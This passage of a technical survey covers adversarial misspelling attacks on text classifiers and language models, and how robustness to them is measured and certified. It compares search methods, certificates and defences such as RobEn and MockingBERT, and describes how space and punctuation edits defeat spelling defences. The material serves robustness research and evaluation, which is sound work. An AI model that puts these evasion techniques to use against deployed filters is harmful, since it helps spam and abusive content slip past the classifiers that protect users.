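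Looser rules also let in edits that change the meaning. In one example from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, Charmer turns "are not able to be searched" into "are Got able to be searched". A reader could easily take this to mean that the articles *can* be searched. The stricter rules would block this edit because they protect first letters and words as short as "not". Some of Charmer's extra successes may therefore be texts that people would also read differently.

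### Two edits that work only together

Like Pruthi and colleagues' two-edit attack, Charmer can miss failures that depend on a combination of edits. Suppose a model labels the review "A superb and moving film" positive as long as either word of praise is intact. The table gives invented figures for the model's confidence in that label.

| Words misspelled | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
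| "superb" | 94% |
| "moving" | 94% |
| "film" | 85% |
| "film" and "superb" | 83% |
| "film" and "moving" | 83% |
| "superb" and "moving" | 20% |

If the rules allow two misspelled words, greedy search starts with "film" and gets no lower than 83 per cent. Misspelling "superb" and "moving" together would have changed the answer, but greedy search misses this pair because misspelling either word alone has little effect while the other is spelled correctly.

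Ranking fails in the same way because it also puts "film" at the top. A beam of two would succeed because it would keep "film" and one of the words of praise, then try adding the other. But in a longer review with eight words like "film", those words would fill even a beam of eight and leave no room for "superb".

If the rules allow three misspelled words, greedy search does find a successful attack on the review, but it uses one more misspelling than necessary. The weakness of a search may therefore show only when the limit on edits is tight.

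Particle swarm had a success rate 7.7 percentage points higher than greedy search on the Yelp reviews, so greedy search missed a failure in at least 77 of every 1,000 reviews.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, tested a search that uses gradients to pick up to five influential words at a time, tries their replacements in combination and keeps the best result. They compared it with a greedy search that used the same replacements but altered one word at a time. Both attacks targeted a word-level CNN and could alter up to 20 per cent of the words.

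| Texts | One word at a time | Up to five words together |
|---|---|---|
| News articles (real or fake) | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails (spam or legitimate) | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The joint search was also several times faster. However, the victim model randomly switched off 5 per cent of its units during the attack, so its output varied slightly between calls. Lei and colleagues note that this noise can hide the effect of a single replacement more easily than the larger effect of five together. Part of the improvement may therefore come from coping with noise, and the improvement might be smaller on a model with stable outputs.

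The method doesn't carry over directly to misspellings. Five words with 258 candidate misspellings each have more than a trillion combinations, counting those that leave some words unchanged. Two words have about 67,000, few enough to try on a handful of texts but too many for a large test set.

### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

Lei and colleagues prove that finding the most damaging set of replacements is NP-hard for classifiers in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a given target. Each word stands for a number, and replacing the word changes its number to zero. If the classifier's output depends on how close the total is to the target, a method that always found the best attack would also solve the subset-sum problem. The proof rules out a general shortcut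 when the number of edits can grow with the text, but exhaustive search remains possible when only one or two edits are allowed.

Greedy search can still come with a guarantee if the effects of the edits have diminishing returns. Let *f*(*X*) be the highest score for the wrong label that an attacker can reach by altering only words in the set *X*. The function is submodular if, whenever *Y* contains all of *X* and *w* is a word outside *Y*,

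$$f(X\cup\{w\})-f(X)\;\ge\;f(Y\cup\{w\})-f(Y)$$

Under this condition, altering a word never helps the attacker more after other words have been altered than before. The review of the "superb and moving film" violates the condition, because misspelling "moving" lowers the model's confidence by 1 point in the original review but by 74 points once "superb" is misspelled.

If *f* is submodular, a greedy search that alters *m* words achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible increase. The reasoning is short. At any stage, altering all the words in the best set would close the gap between the current score and the best one. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding those words one at a time to the current set must sum to at least that gap, so at least one of them closes 1/*m* of it. Greedy search picks a word that does at least as well. After *m* steps,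 the remaining share of the gap is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^m\le\frac{1}{e}\approx 0.37$$

This guarantee covers only the score, so greedy search may still fail to change the answer. Suppose the wrong label needs 8 more points to win, and the best attack would add 10. Greedy search is guaranteed to add at least 6.3, so it may fail on a text that the best attack would break. It is certain to succeed only if the best attack could add at least 12.7 points.

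The proof also assumes that greedy search can revise its earlier replacements when it adds a word. The attacks in this section normally keep earlier replacements to save queries, so the guarantee generally wouldn't cover them even if *f* were submodular.

Lei and colleagues prove that *f* is submodular for two types of network, under narrow conditions:

- **A simplified word-level CNN.** The windows of words that it examines must not overlap, and its output weights must not be negative. It must have no dropout (random switching-off of units) and no softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. The attacker may use only replacements that don't lower the response of any of its filters.
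- **A recurrent network with a one-number memory.** The network reads the text in order and carries a single number from each word to the next. The weights on that number must be positive, and the function that updates it must never decrease and must have a slope that never increases.

Common choices for that update function don't meet the last condition. ReLU's slope, for example, rises from zero to one as its input becomes positive. The theorems also don't cover the models in the paper's experiments, since the CNN used dropout and the LSTM had 512 hidden units.

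The 63 per cent guarantee doesn't apply to BERT and current large language models, which are much further from meeting these conditions. They carry thousands of numbers from layer to layer, use both positive and negative weights, and let every word affect how they process others. A misspelling can also change how many fragments a word splits into, while the proofs assume that each replacement fills the same slot as the original.

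Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers, the family of models that includes BERT, may nevertheless be approximately submodular. That would help explain why greedy search came within 3.2 points of a beam of eight on the Yelp reviews. But a beam of eight can miss the same combinations that greedy search misses, and particle swarm found more failures than either. Without a proof for the particular model, an evaluator can't guarantee a limit on how many failures greedy search has missed.

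## Exact answers and guaranteed bounds

To find out how many failures an attack missed, an evaluator can compare its result with the exact robust accuracy, found by trying every perturbation in the set. If the set is too large for that, certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy to compare with the attack's upper bound.

### Checking an attack against every typo

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) kept the set small enough for exact counting by allowing each letter only one replacement, a neighbouring key. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, which gives 26 single typos, 325 pairs and 2,600 triples, or 2,951 altered versions in all.

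Each version takes one forward pass through the model. A single film review from SST had up to 206 versions with one typo allowed, 21,116 with two and 1,436,026 with three, counting the original. A single news item from AG News had up to 260,282 versions with two typos allowed. By the same formula, three typos would give about 62 million, and the researchers stopped at two.

They then ran HotFlip, the gradient-based attack, on the same models, small convolutional networks that read characters. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

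| Texts and typos allowed | Training | No attack | HotFlip | Every typo tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, three | Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Film reviews, three | On HotFlip's typos | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Film reviews, three | For provable robustness | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| News items, two | Ordinary | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| News items, two | On HotFlip's typos | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
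| News items, two | For provable robustness | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

On the ordinary film-review model, HotFlip found 62 per cent of the failures and overstated robust accuracy by 26 points. On the model trained on HotFlip's typos, it found about 8 per cent of the failures and overstated robust accuracy by 49 points. When measured with HotFlip, this second model's robust accuracy is slightly higher than that of the model in the third row, but its true robust accuracy is only about a third as high.

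Some of the missed failures needed only one wrong letter. Changing "seen" to "sern" reversed the predicted sentiment of the sentence about the million times. HotFlip didn't find this failure, even though it could change three letters.

HotFlip missed much less when each review had fewer possible versions. In a test with synonyms instead of typos, no review had more than 5,136 versions, and HotFlip overstated the ordinary model's robust accuracy by only 1.5 points. That test also used a word-level model, which may explain some of the difference.

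### Mixing several kinds of typo

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, made the same comparison for combinations of swaps, deletions, insertions and keyboard slips. They too had to restrict the edits, allowing up to two of each type in the first 30 or 35 characters of news items, and only one of each type anywhere in SST-2 reviews. A text of 300 characters has 20,252,321,116 versions with up to four deletions and one keyboard slip, and testing them all would take 234 days at 1,000 queries per second.

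The training method A3T searches for the most damaging swap, deletion or insertion, then covers all the keyboard slips at once with a mathematical box. The table shows accuracy on SST-2 under HotFlip, then exact robust accuracy. The A3T figures are for the version that tries all the edits the box doesn't cover.

| Training | Swap and slip | Deletion and slip | Insertion and slip |
|---|---|---|---|
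| Ordinary | 36.5 / 23.0 | 50.7 / 25.8 | 51.0 / 24.4 |
| On HotFlip's typos | 63.9 / 34.8 | 67.1 / 38.0 | 70.4 / 33.4 |
| A3T | 57.1 / 48.7 | 62.5 / 44.8 | 65.0 / 55.2 |

An evaluator who used HotFlip to choose between the two defended models would pick the less robust one in all three tests.

Training a model on HotFlip's typos doesn't always make HotFlip a less accurate measure of that model's robustness. On the news items, HotFlip overstated the ordinary model's robust accuracy by 11 to 20 points, but overstated the HotFlip-trained model's by only 1 to 3. The gap on news also narrowed in Huang and colleagues' test. The size of the gap on an undefended model therefore doesn't reliably predict its size on a defended one.

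### Putting a box around every misspelling

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can prove that a model is robust without trying each version of a text. It finds a range for each of the network's inputs that covers all the permitted misspellings, then bounds how much the output could change within those ranges.

Suppose a network represents a text by two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The original text gives (2, 1), and its only two permitted misspellings give (1, 1) and (2, 2). Both numbers always lie between 1 and 2, so the box is a square. The network computes

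$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2+1),\quad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-2),\quad \text{margin}=2h_1-h_2+3$$

The margin is the score of the correct label minus the score of the other label, so the answer is right whenever the margin is positive. IBP goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. *h*₁ is smallest when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 2, and largest the other way round, so it lies between 0 and 2.
2. *h*₂ is smallest when both inputs are 1 and largest when both are 2, so it also lies between 0 and 2.
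3. The margin is smallest when *h*₁ = 0 and *h*₂ = 2, which gives 1.

The margin can't fall below 1, so neither misspelling changes the answer. The proof takes two passes, one for the lower limits and one for the upper limits, however many misspellings the box contains.

The true margins are 6 for the original and 5 and 3 for the misspellings, so the bound of 1 is lower than the smallest true margin, 3. This is because the bound combines *h*₁ = 0, which requires *x*₁ = 1, with *h*₂ = 2, which requires *x*₁ = 2. If the last constant were 1 instead of 3, the true margins would be 4, 3 and 1, but the bound would be −1. The model would be right on every version, but IBP would fail to prove it, so a text without a certificate may still be robust.

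Huang and colleagues get a tighter bound by running each single typo through the first layer separately and drawing the box around the results. In the example, *h*₁ then lies between 1 and 2, and the bound on the lowest margin rises to 3, which is exact. To allow two typos, they double the change each typo makes to the input. If one typo changes the input by *a* and another by *b*, the pair changes it by *a* + *b*, which is halfway between 2*a* and 2*b*. The enlarged region therefore contains every pair. Checking a film review takes at most 206 runs of the first layer and two passes through the rest of the network, instead of 1.4 million full passes.

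However, the bound is very loose on models with ordinary training. The models in the table's "provable robustness" rows were trained to keep it tight, which lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.6 points on film reviews and 1.9 on news items. The drop was much larger when Zhang and colleagues used boxes for both swaps and keyboard slips on SST-2, where ordinary accuracy fell from 77.0 to 58.8 per cent. Huang and colleagues expect the bounds to loosen as networks get deeper.

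### Certifying an edit distance in one pass

A box needs inputs of a fixed length, so it can't contain insertions or deletions. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid this problem by limiting how much any single edit can change the model's scores. (Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance.) Their method, LipsLev, certifies a text for

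$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{g}{G}\right\rfloor$$

edits, where *g* is the margin between the correct label and its closest rival, and *G*, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that one edit can change that margin. With more than two labels, LipsLev calculates *r* for each rival and takes the smallest. If the margin is 2.7 and *G* is 1, two edits can lower the margin to 0.7 at worst, so the certificate covers two edits.

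The networks in the main experiments turn each character into a vector, apply one convolution to windows of 5 or 10 characters, and add up the results. The sum doesn't depend on where each window sits, so inserting a letter changes it only through the windows around that letter, even though all the later letters shift. LipsLev calculates a limit on how much each layer can enlarge a change and multiplies the limits to get *G*. Between layers, it measures change with the ERP distance, which extends edit distance to sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the ERP distance, and replacing one adds the distance between the old and new vectors.

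During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by its limit, so *G* never exceeds 1. With ordinary training on SST-2, *G* was between 129 and 2,850, depending on how the researchers measured vector length, and no review got a certificate.

This guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. On unaltered SST-2 reviews, the networks scored 86 to 89 per cent with ordinary training and 63 to 67 per cent with LipsLev. Giving every review the same label would score 55.7 per cent.

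The table compares LipsLev's certificates with exact robust accuracy and accuracy under Charmer. For each dataset, it shows the network version with the highest certified accuracy at two edits.

| Texts | No attack | One edit: certified | One edit: exact | One edit: Charmer | Two edits: certified | Two edits: Charmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8 | 38.8 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 13.9 | 46.5 |
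| SST-2 | 69.7 | 18.7 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 1.8 | 26.1 |
| IMDb | 69.6 | 28.7 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 6.8 | 52.2 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 75.3 | 79.3 |

With one edit, Charmer came within 0.2 points of the exact robust accuracy on every dataset, so nearly all of the gap between 38.8 and 62.2 per cent on AG-News comes from loose certificates. Charmer may not be as accurate on BERT, which is far more complex than these single-convolution networks.

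Computing exact robust accuracy for one edit took up to 33,742 passes per SST-2 review and 85,686 per AG-News item. For two edits, the exhaustive search did not finish in the time allowed. The certificates were tightest on Fake-News, but those figures come from only 50 articles. Longer texts are generally easier to certify, perhaps because each character matters less.

On AG-News, exhaustive search took 29 seconds per item, Charmer took 7 seconds, and a LipsLev certificate took about a hundredth of a second. The paper describes LipsLev as four to seven orders of magnitude faster than exhaustive search, but by its published times LipsLev is about 900 to 138,000 times faster, or three to five orders of magnitude.

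### Certificates for transformers

LipsLev doesn't cover transformers, because nobody has a usable bound on how much one edit can change how a text splits into fragments. A standard transformer also has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a 2026 tutorial, still describes LipsLev as a first step into text.

Randomised smoothing works with any type of model. It deletes a random selection of tokens, the units the model reads, and classifies what is left. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label. Suppose it deletes each token with probability 0.9, and 85 per cent of the remaining fragments get the correct label. If an attacker replaces one token, smoothing deletes the replacement 90 per cent of the time, leaving what the original text would have left. The correct label's share can therefore fall by at most 10 points. For *r* replaced tokens, the largest possible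 fall is 1 − 0.9*ʳ*. After four replacements, the correct label still has at least 50.6 per cent of the votes, so the certificate covers four replacements.

*CERT-ED* (2024) uses this idea with a fixed deletion rate and covers insertions and deletions as well as replacements. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) raise the deletion rate for longer texts and apply the method to RoBERTa, a transformer. They report that the average certified distance rose by more than 50 per cent, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most 2 per cent. They also state that LipsLev's accuracy and guarantees are much lower than those of smoothing.

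Abad Rocamora and colleagues found the opposite on AG-News, where an earlier deletion method certified 4.6 per cent of items as robust to one edit and LipsLev certified 38.8 per cent. But they applied the deletion method to networks trained for LipsLev and deleted 90 per cent of the characters, apparently without retraining the networks on the shortened text. Even so, the deletion method certified more reviews than LipsLev on SST-2.

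AdaptDel's certificates apply to the whole voting system, so they give no lower bound for RoBERTa on its own. The system takes 1,000 samples to classify a text and another 4,000 to certify it. Each certificate has 95 per cent confidence, so on average up to 5 per cent of the texts in a test could receive a false one.

AdaptDel also counts edits in tokens, so one misspelling can count as several edits. If "beautiful" is a single token and "beuatiful" splits into four, swapping the two letters counts as four edits.

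*CluCERT* (2025) certifies the robustness of large language models, but only against replaced tokens. It compares two texts position by position, so its guarantee doesn't cover a misspelling that changes the number of tokens.

### Reading the bracket

Suppose an attack leaves a model with 70 per cent accuracy on 1,000 texts, and certificates prove it robust on 400 of them. The model is provably wrong on some version of 300 texts, and the other 300 are undecided. Its robust accuracy therefore lies between 40 and 70 per cent, and there is no reason to take the midpoint as an estimate.

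| Next step | Lower bound | Upper bound | Undecided texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 70% | 300 |
| A stronger attack breaks 100 more texts | 40% | 60% | 200 |
| A tighter proof certifies 120 more | 52% | 60% | 80 |
| An exhaustive search breaks 50 of the rest and clears 30 | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The two bounds must refer to the same model and texts. The certificate must cover every misspelling the rules allow, and the attack must use only those misspellings. For example, a swap counts as two edits, so if the rules allow swaps, the evaluator needs LipsLev's certificate for two edits, and the lower bound on AG-News falls from 38.8 to 13.9 per cent.

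With two edits of any kind allowed, the AG-News bracket runs from 13.9 to 46.5 per cent. The true value is probably nearer the top, since Charmer was almost exact for one edit and the certificates were loose. In *DecisionRobust* (2026), Charmer also had the highest success rate of eight text-editing attacks on each of the four groups of texts that all eight covered. But the one-edit test doesn't measure how many pairs of edits Charmer misses.

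None of these edit-distance certificates applies to an unmodified BERT. For that model, an evaluator can lower the upper bound with stronger attacks or keep the perturbation set small enough to try every member.

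## When a cheap attack misjudges a defence

No edit-distance certificate covers an ordinary BERT, so researchers who defend it against misspellings usually rely on attacks to show that the defence works. The result depends on which misspellings the attack may use and how thoroughly it searches them. Jezabek and Singh compared two defences on short film reviews. One led by 16 points when the attack could edit only letters, but the other led by 23 points when the attack could also add and remove spaces.

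### Correcting the words first

In 2019, Pruthi and colleagues proposed defending a classifier with a word recogniser, a separate model that predicts the intended words and passes its predictions to the classifier. It represents each word by its first and last letters and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order. A bidirectional LSTM processes the whole sentence in this form and picks each word from a vocabulary of 10,000.

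When the system doesn't recognise a word, it can leave the word as typed, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or consult a second recogniser with a vocabulary of 78,470 words. The share of wrong words was 10.6 per cent with the neutral word and 6.9 per cent with the second recogniser. But the neutral word protected BERT at least as well. After one edit, BERT's accuracy was 75.0 per cent with the neutral word and 73.0 per cent with the second recogniser, compared with 45.8 per cent with no defence.

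Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the share of misspellings that still reach the classifier as distinct inputs. That share was 11.3 per cent with the neutral word and 14.7 per cent with the second recogniser, so the neutral word left the attacker fewer options. But the two-point difference in accuracy is weak evidence for their explanation, because the defended BERT scores under all four edit types are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of only 200 reviews.

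The recogniser's input doesn't change when two inner letters swap places. With the neutral word, BERT therefore scored 88.3 per cent both on clean text and after two swaps. An attack that picks edits at random, such as WordScoreAttack, would waste every query it used on a swap and have fewer left for edits that might work.

### Giving similar spellings the same code

In RobEn, short for "robust encodings", Jones and colleagues sort the 100,000 most frequent words into groups and replace each word with the most frequent member of its group, rather than trying to recover the intended word. A misspelling gets the same replacement as the most frequent word it could have come from. Anything else becomes a marker that BERT uses for a missing word. The classifier then trains on the converted text.

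The difficulty is that different words can share a misspelling. Inserting a letter into "at" gives "aut", and so does deleting one from "aunt". If the two words are in different groups, an attacker can move one of them into the other's group. Putting all such words together prevents this, but then chains of shared misspellings also merge words such as "at" and "about", and the classifier can't tell them apart. The better version of RobEn chooses groups that balance the two aims:

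$$\Phi=\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab},\qquad \mathrm{Stab}=-\sum_i\rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)|$$

Here *ρ*(*wᵢ*) is the frequency of the word *wᵢ*, and |*B*_π(*wᵢ*)| is the number of different outputs its misspellings can produce. Fid (fidelity) falls when frequent words share a group. Jones and colleagues set *γ* to 0.3, which gave the highest robust accuracy on their SST-2 development data.

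On SST-2, the defence converts 66 per cent of reviews to a single text however an attacker misspells them, provided that each word has at most one edit and keeps its first and last letters. Most reviews have fewer than nine possible conversions, so an evaluator can query all of them and get the exact robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was 80.7 per cent, even though the attacker could misspell every word. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean text from 93.8 to 83.1 per cent.

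### Replacing the tokenizer

MockingBERT, the defence named in the title of Jezabek and Singh's paper, replaces the first stage of BERT. That stage splits text into fragments and looks up each fragment's embedding, a list of 768 numbers that the rest of the model uses. MockingBERT instead passes the characters, including spaces, through three layers of bidirectional LSTMs. At each character, it estimates whether a fragment ends there and what the fragment's embedding should be.

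Jezabek and Singh took 64,000 sentences from books and recorded the fragments and embeddings that BERT produced for the correct spelling. They then misspelt some of the text and trained MockingBERT to give the same embeddings despite the misspellings. These were insertions, deletions, swaps, split words and joined words, the same types that WordScoreAttack uses. The classifier needs no retraining.

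RobEn gives many misspellings exactly the same output, while MockingBERT is only meant to make their outputs similar. With MockingBERT, nearly every new misspelling can give the classifier a slightly different input, so an evaluator has no short list of outputs to check.

### Space edits reverse the ranking

Jezabek and Singh tested both defences with WordScoreAttack on 500 texts per task, allowing up to ten misspelt words and four tries per word. The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy with no attack, with letter edits only, and with letter and space edits. It shows results for the better version of RobEn and for the version of MockingBERT trained on the embeddings of a general-purpose BERT.

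| Task | No defence | RobEn | MockingBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 88.0 / 60.6 / 58.6 | 78.6 / 72.0 / 53.8 | 86.8 / 70.6 / 69.0 |
| SST-2 | 91.4 / 42.2 / 38.8 | 75.8 / 72.6 / 33.8 | 86.2 / 57.0 / 56.8 |
| SST-5 | 56.2 / 5.8 / 5.0 | 41.0 / 34.6 / 6.0 | 51.6 / 10.8 / 13.2 |
| Yelp-2 | 95.2 / 71.2 / 70.4 | 90.4 / 86.4 / 71.0 | 95.2 / 88.6 / 89.8 |
| Yelp-5 | 61.8 / 27.2 / 25.0 | 52.4 / 42.6 / 26.0 | 60.0 / 40.8 / 41.0 |

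With letter edits only, RobEn leads on four of the five tasks, but by a clear margin only on the two SST tasks. With space edits, MockingBERT leads on all five, and RobEn does worse than no defence on IMDb and SST-2.

RobEn fails when a space splits a word because it converts each string between spaces separately. It treats "cin ema" as two words, neither of which is a one-letter misspelling of "cinema". MockingBERT processes the space as another character.

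However, a model that processes spaces still needs training on misplaced ones. When Jezabek and Singh trained MockingBERT without space edits, it scored 74.4 per cent on IMDb under letter edits, higher than RobEn, but only 60.2 when the attack could use spaces. Training on space edits raised the score under attacks with spaces to 69.0 but lowered the score under letter edits to 70.6.

Each column of the comparison favours one defence. RobEn is designed to cover every type of letter edit used, and the wider set matches MockingBERT's training. Neither set includes replacing one letter with another, which RobEn also covers but MockingBERT was not trained on. A third column with replacements might have changed the ranking again.

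### What the comparison can establish

When the rules also allow space edits, accuracy can rise only through search noise, as it did for undefended RoBERTa on IMDb and Yelp-2. Accuracy rose in ten more of the 50 pairs of scores that Jezabek and Singh published for BERT and RoBERTa. All ten were among MockingBERT's 20 pairs, where the average change was almost exactly zero.

The largest of these rises was 2.4 points, so RobEn's 1.4-point lead on IMDb could be search noise. Space edits lowered RobEn's scores in all 20 pairs by at least 6.6 points, which is far too much to be search noise.

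Variation between runs doesn't reveal the failures that every run missed. Jezabek and Singh ran the "exhaustive" attack only on undefended BERT because it took too much computation, so they couldn't use it to check how much each defence helped or which was better. An attack can also overstate one model's robustness more than another's, as HotFlip did in the tests with exact counts.

On SST-2, Jones and colleagues tested RobEn with a beam search as well as the exact test. The search kept five partial solutions and tried only a few misspellings per word, but the robust accuracy it measured, 82.1 per cent, was only 1.4 points too high. RobEn maps most misspellings to the same few inputs, so even a limited search covers nearly all of those inputs. MockingBERT gives an attacker many more distinct inputs, and four random tries per word cover only a small share of them, so its scores probably overstate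 its robust accuracy by more than the beam search overstated RobEn's.

A ranking is secure if the better defence's lower bound is above the worse defence's upper bound, as it is for letter edits on SST-2. RobEn's exact score in the original tests was 80.7 per cent with every word open to attack, while MockingBERT had already fallen to 57.0 per cent with at most ten misspelt words. The tests used different samples of reviews, but that is unlikely to explain a 24-point gap.

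The ranking reverses with space edits, but this result is less certain. MockingBERT's 56.8 per cent and RobEn's 33.8 per cent are both upper bounds, and a better search could lower either. MockingBERT may well be the better defence against split words, but the comparison doesn't prove it.

Jezabek and Singh's copy of RobEn also seems to have been weaker than the original. It scored 75.8 per cent on clean SST-2 reviews, compared with 83.1 in the original tests, and they don't explain the difference. They could have computed its exact score for letter edits using fewer than nine queries each for most of these reviews, while WordScoreAttack may use 40.

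### Which restriction protects RobEn

Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer, their greedy character-level attack, to test the word recogniser and RobEn on SST-2, with BERT as the classifier. They started with five restrictions based on the earlier papers, then lifted each one while keeping the other four. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with up to ten edits per review.

| Restriction lifted | Word recogniser | RobEn |
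|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 0.96 |
| Leave words under four letters alone | 74.6 | 0.96 |
| Never edit a word twice | 74.1 | 5.5 |
| Keep the last letter | 93.9 | 71.7 |
| Keep the first letter | 98.6 | 88.9 |
| Use only lower-case English letters | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| All five | 100 | 100 |

The attack's success rate rose from 0.96 to 98.09 per cent because it could use characters other than lower-case English letters. The target, a BERT trained on RobEn's better grouping, classified 83.9 per cent of clean reviews correctly. Multiplying that figure by the share of attacks that failed gives an accuracy under attack of 83.1 per cent with all the restrictions and 1.6 per cent when only the letter restriction is lifted.

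The extra characters include spaces, digits and punctuation. RobEn's list of misspellings contains none of these, so a comma inside "charming" can make RobEn replace the whole word with the missing-word marker. A space splits a word in two, and a defence can then replace the pieces with unrelated words. In one example from the unrestricted test, Charmer changed "astounding" to "asto nding", and RobEn converted it to "also nothing". In another, the word recogniser converted "ch rming" to "cold running".

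The published results don't separate spaces from other characters, so we can't tell how much of the jump each caused. Jezabek and Singh's results suggest that spaces alone would cause much of it.

### Too weak a search or too narrow a set

An attack score can be too high because the search missed failures within the permitted set, or because the set left out edits that matter. Let *B* be the set tested and *B*⁺ a larger set that includes everything the evaluator cares about. The total overstatement is

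$$\big[\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{attack}}(B)-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(B)\big]+\big[\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(B)-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(B^+)\big]$$

The first bracket is the search error, which more queries can reduce. The second is the error from too narrow a set, which remains even if the evaluator tries every member of *B*.

For RobEn on SST-2, the search error was 1.4 points, the difference between the beam-search score and the exact score. If *B*⁺ also includes the edits that Charmer used when free to choose any character, robust accuracy on it is at most 1.6 per cent, so the second error is at least 79 points. Jones and colleagues' exact score was correct for their rules, but it didn't measure robustness to a space inside a word.

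Both errors were large for the word recogniser. Jones and colleagues' beam search reduced its accuracy on SST-2 to 53.2 per cent. Charmer, under all five restrictions, reduced it to about 26 per cent, even though its permitted edits were a subset of those Jones and colleagues allowed. The beam search had therefore overstated robust accuracy by about 27 points or more. It tried only deletions on longer words, although insertions did more damage to the recogniser in the 2019 tests. The second error accounted for at most 26 points.

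These figures are approximate because they compare separately trained copies of each defence on different parts of SST-2, but the contrast between the two defences is far too large for that to matter.

### Whether the restrictions are reasonable

The defenders have good reason to restrict the edits, because without a limit the attack could change the text's meaning and the score would not be useful. The rules follow the reading research mentioned earlier, and Pruthi and colleagues point out that spammers need their messages to remain readable.

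This argument supports some of the restrictions much better than others. The rule against editing short words is well justified, because changing one letter can turn "bad" into "bat" or "not" into "now". But lifting that rule did not change RobEn's result, and it raised the success rate against the word recogniser by only four points.

The rule about lower-case letters matters most and has the weakest justification. The research concerns the order of letters inside a word and gives no reason to think that people can't read "charm ing". Typists make this error when they hit the space bar too early. Abad Rocamora and colleagues add that attackers use space edits in practice, but they cite TextBugger, which is a research attack rather than a collection of real spam.

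Readability can even be a reason to allow more characters. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested zero-width spaces, which readers can't see, and found that inserting one after every character made a fine-tuned model lose 72 per cent of its right answers. A filter can remove these characters before classification. Repairing words split by ordinary spaces is harder, because the filter has to decide which spaces belong in the text.

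Abad Rocamora and colleagues also argue that an attack can sacrifice the meaning of one word if the sentence keeps its meaning. This is reasonable for a review with several words of praise, but much less reasonable for a short one that depends on a single adjective. Their similarity scores come from a language model rather than human readers, so some of the successful attacks may be invalid. But even if half of the attacks counted in the 98.09 per cent success rate were invalid, RobEn's accuracy would be only about 43 per cent.

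The restrictions are therefore an acceptable way to define what a score covers, but they don't describe well what an attacker will do. For example, a spammer who finds that swapped letters no longer work can try inserting a space instead.

### Training on the attack's own misspellings

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data, is more promising than correcting spelling. They trained BERT on Charmer's single edits and then attacked it with one-edit Charmer. The attack's success rate fell from 64.0 to 20.3 per cent. Accuracy on clean text fell from 92.4 to 87.2 per cent, but accuracy under attack rose from about 33 to 69 per cent.

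In 2019, the same general approach raised BERT's accuracy after one edit from 45.8 to only 47.0 per cent. Part of the difference may be because Pruthi and colleagues trained on a random selection of successful misspellings, while Charmer searches for the most damaging one.

The newer result also has a weakness, because the same attack, Charmer, generated both the training examples and the test examples. Charmer came very close to the exact answer for one edit on small networks, but nobody has published a similar check on this BERT. The test also provides little evidence about robustness to several edits at once.

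*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) further reduces the computation needed to train on misspellings. Its method computes one gradient on the clean text and uses it to choose the single-character variant that should raise the loss most. Like HotFlip, it relies on a linear approximation, which is least reliable for large changes. The paper reports that deleting a letter often breaks a word into different fragments and moves its embedding far from anything in the training data. The method may therefore train on the wrong misspellings, and a test that chose its edits the same way could miss the same failures.

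## Testing large language models for misspellings

Most of the attacks described so far targeted small classifiers that the evaluator could run on one machine and that returned a probability for every label. Large language models, such as GPT or Gemini, generate text instead, and evaluators often pay a company for every call. Robust accuracy has the same definition for these models, but it is more expensive to measure and easier to measure incorrectly.

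### What a search costs

Providers usually charge by the token, and charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. Prices vary and change often, so this example assumes $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Suppose a 110-word review takes 150 tokens and the instructions take 50. If the model answers with a label of five tokens, each query costs $0.00045. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, each query costs about $0.0105.

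By the earlier estimate, trying every possible single edit in a review of this length takes about 8,000 queries, while WordScoreAttack's one-edit mode used 133. The table gives the cost of testing 500 reviews.

| Test | Queries per review | Label only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random set of typos | 1 | $0.23 | $5 |
| WordScoreAttack, one edit | 133 | $30 | $695 |
| Every single edit | 8,000 | $1,800 | $41,800 |

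Longer texts require more queries, and each query costs more. A text of 1,100 words has ten times as many places for a typo as the short review, and each query contains about ten times as much text. Trying every single edit would cost about $252, compared with $3.60 for the short review, even without any reasoning.

### Text without probabilities

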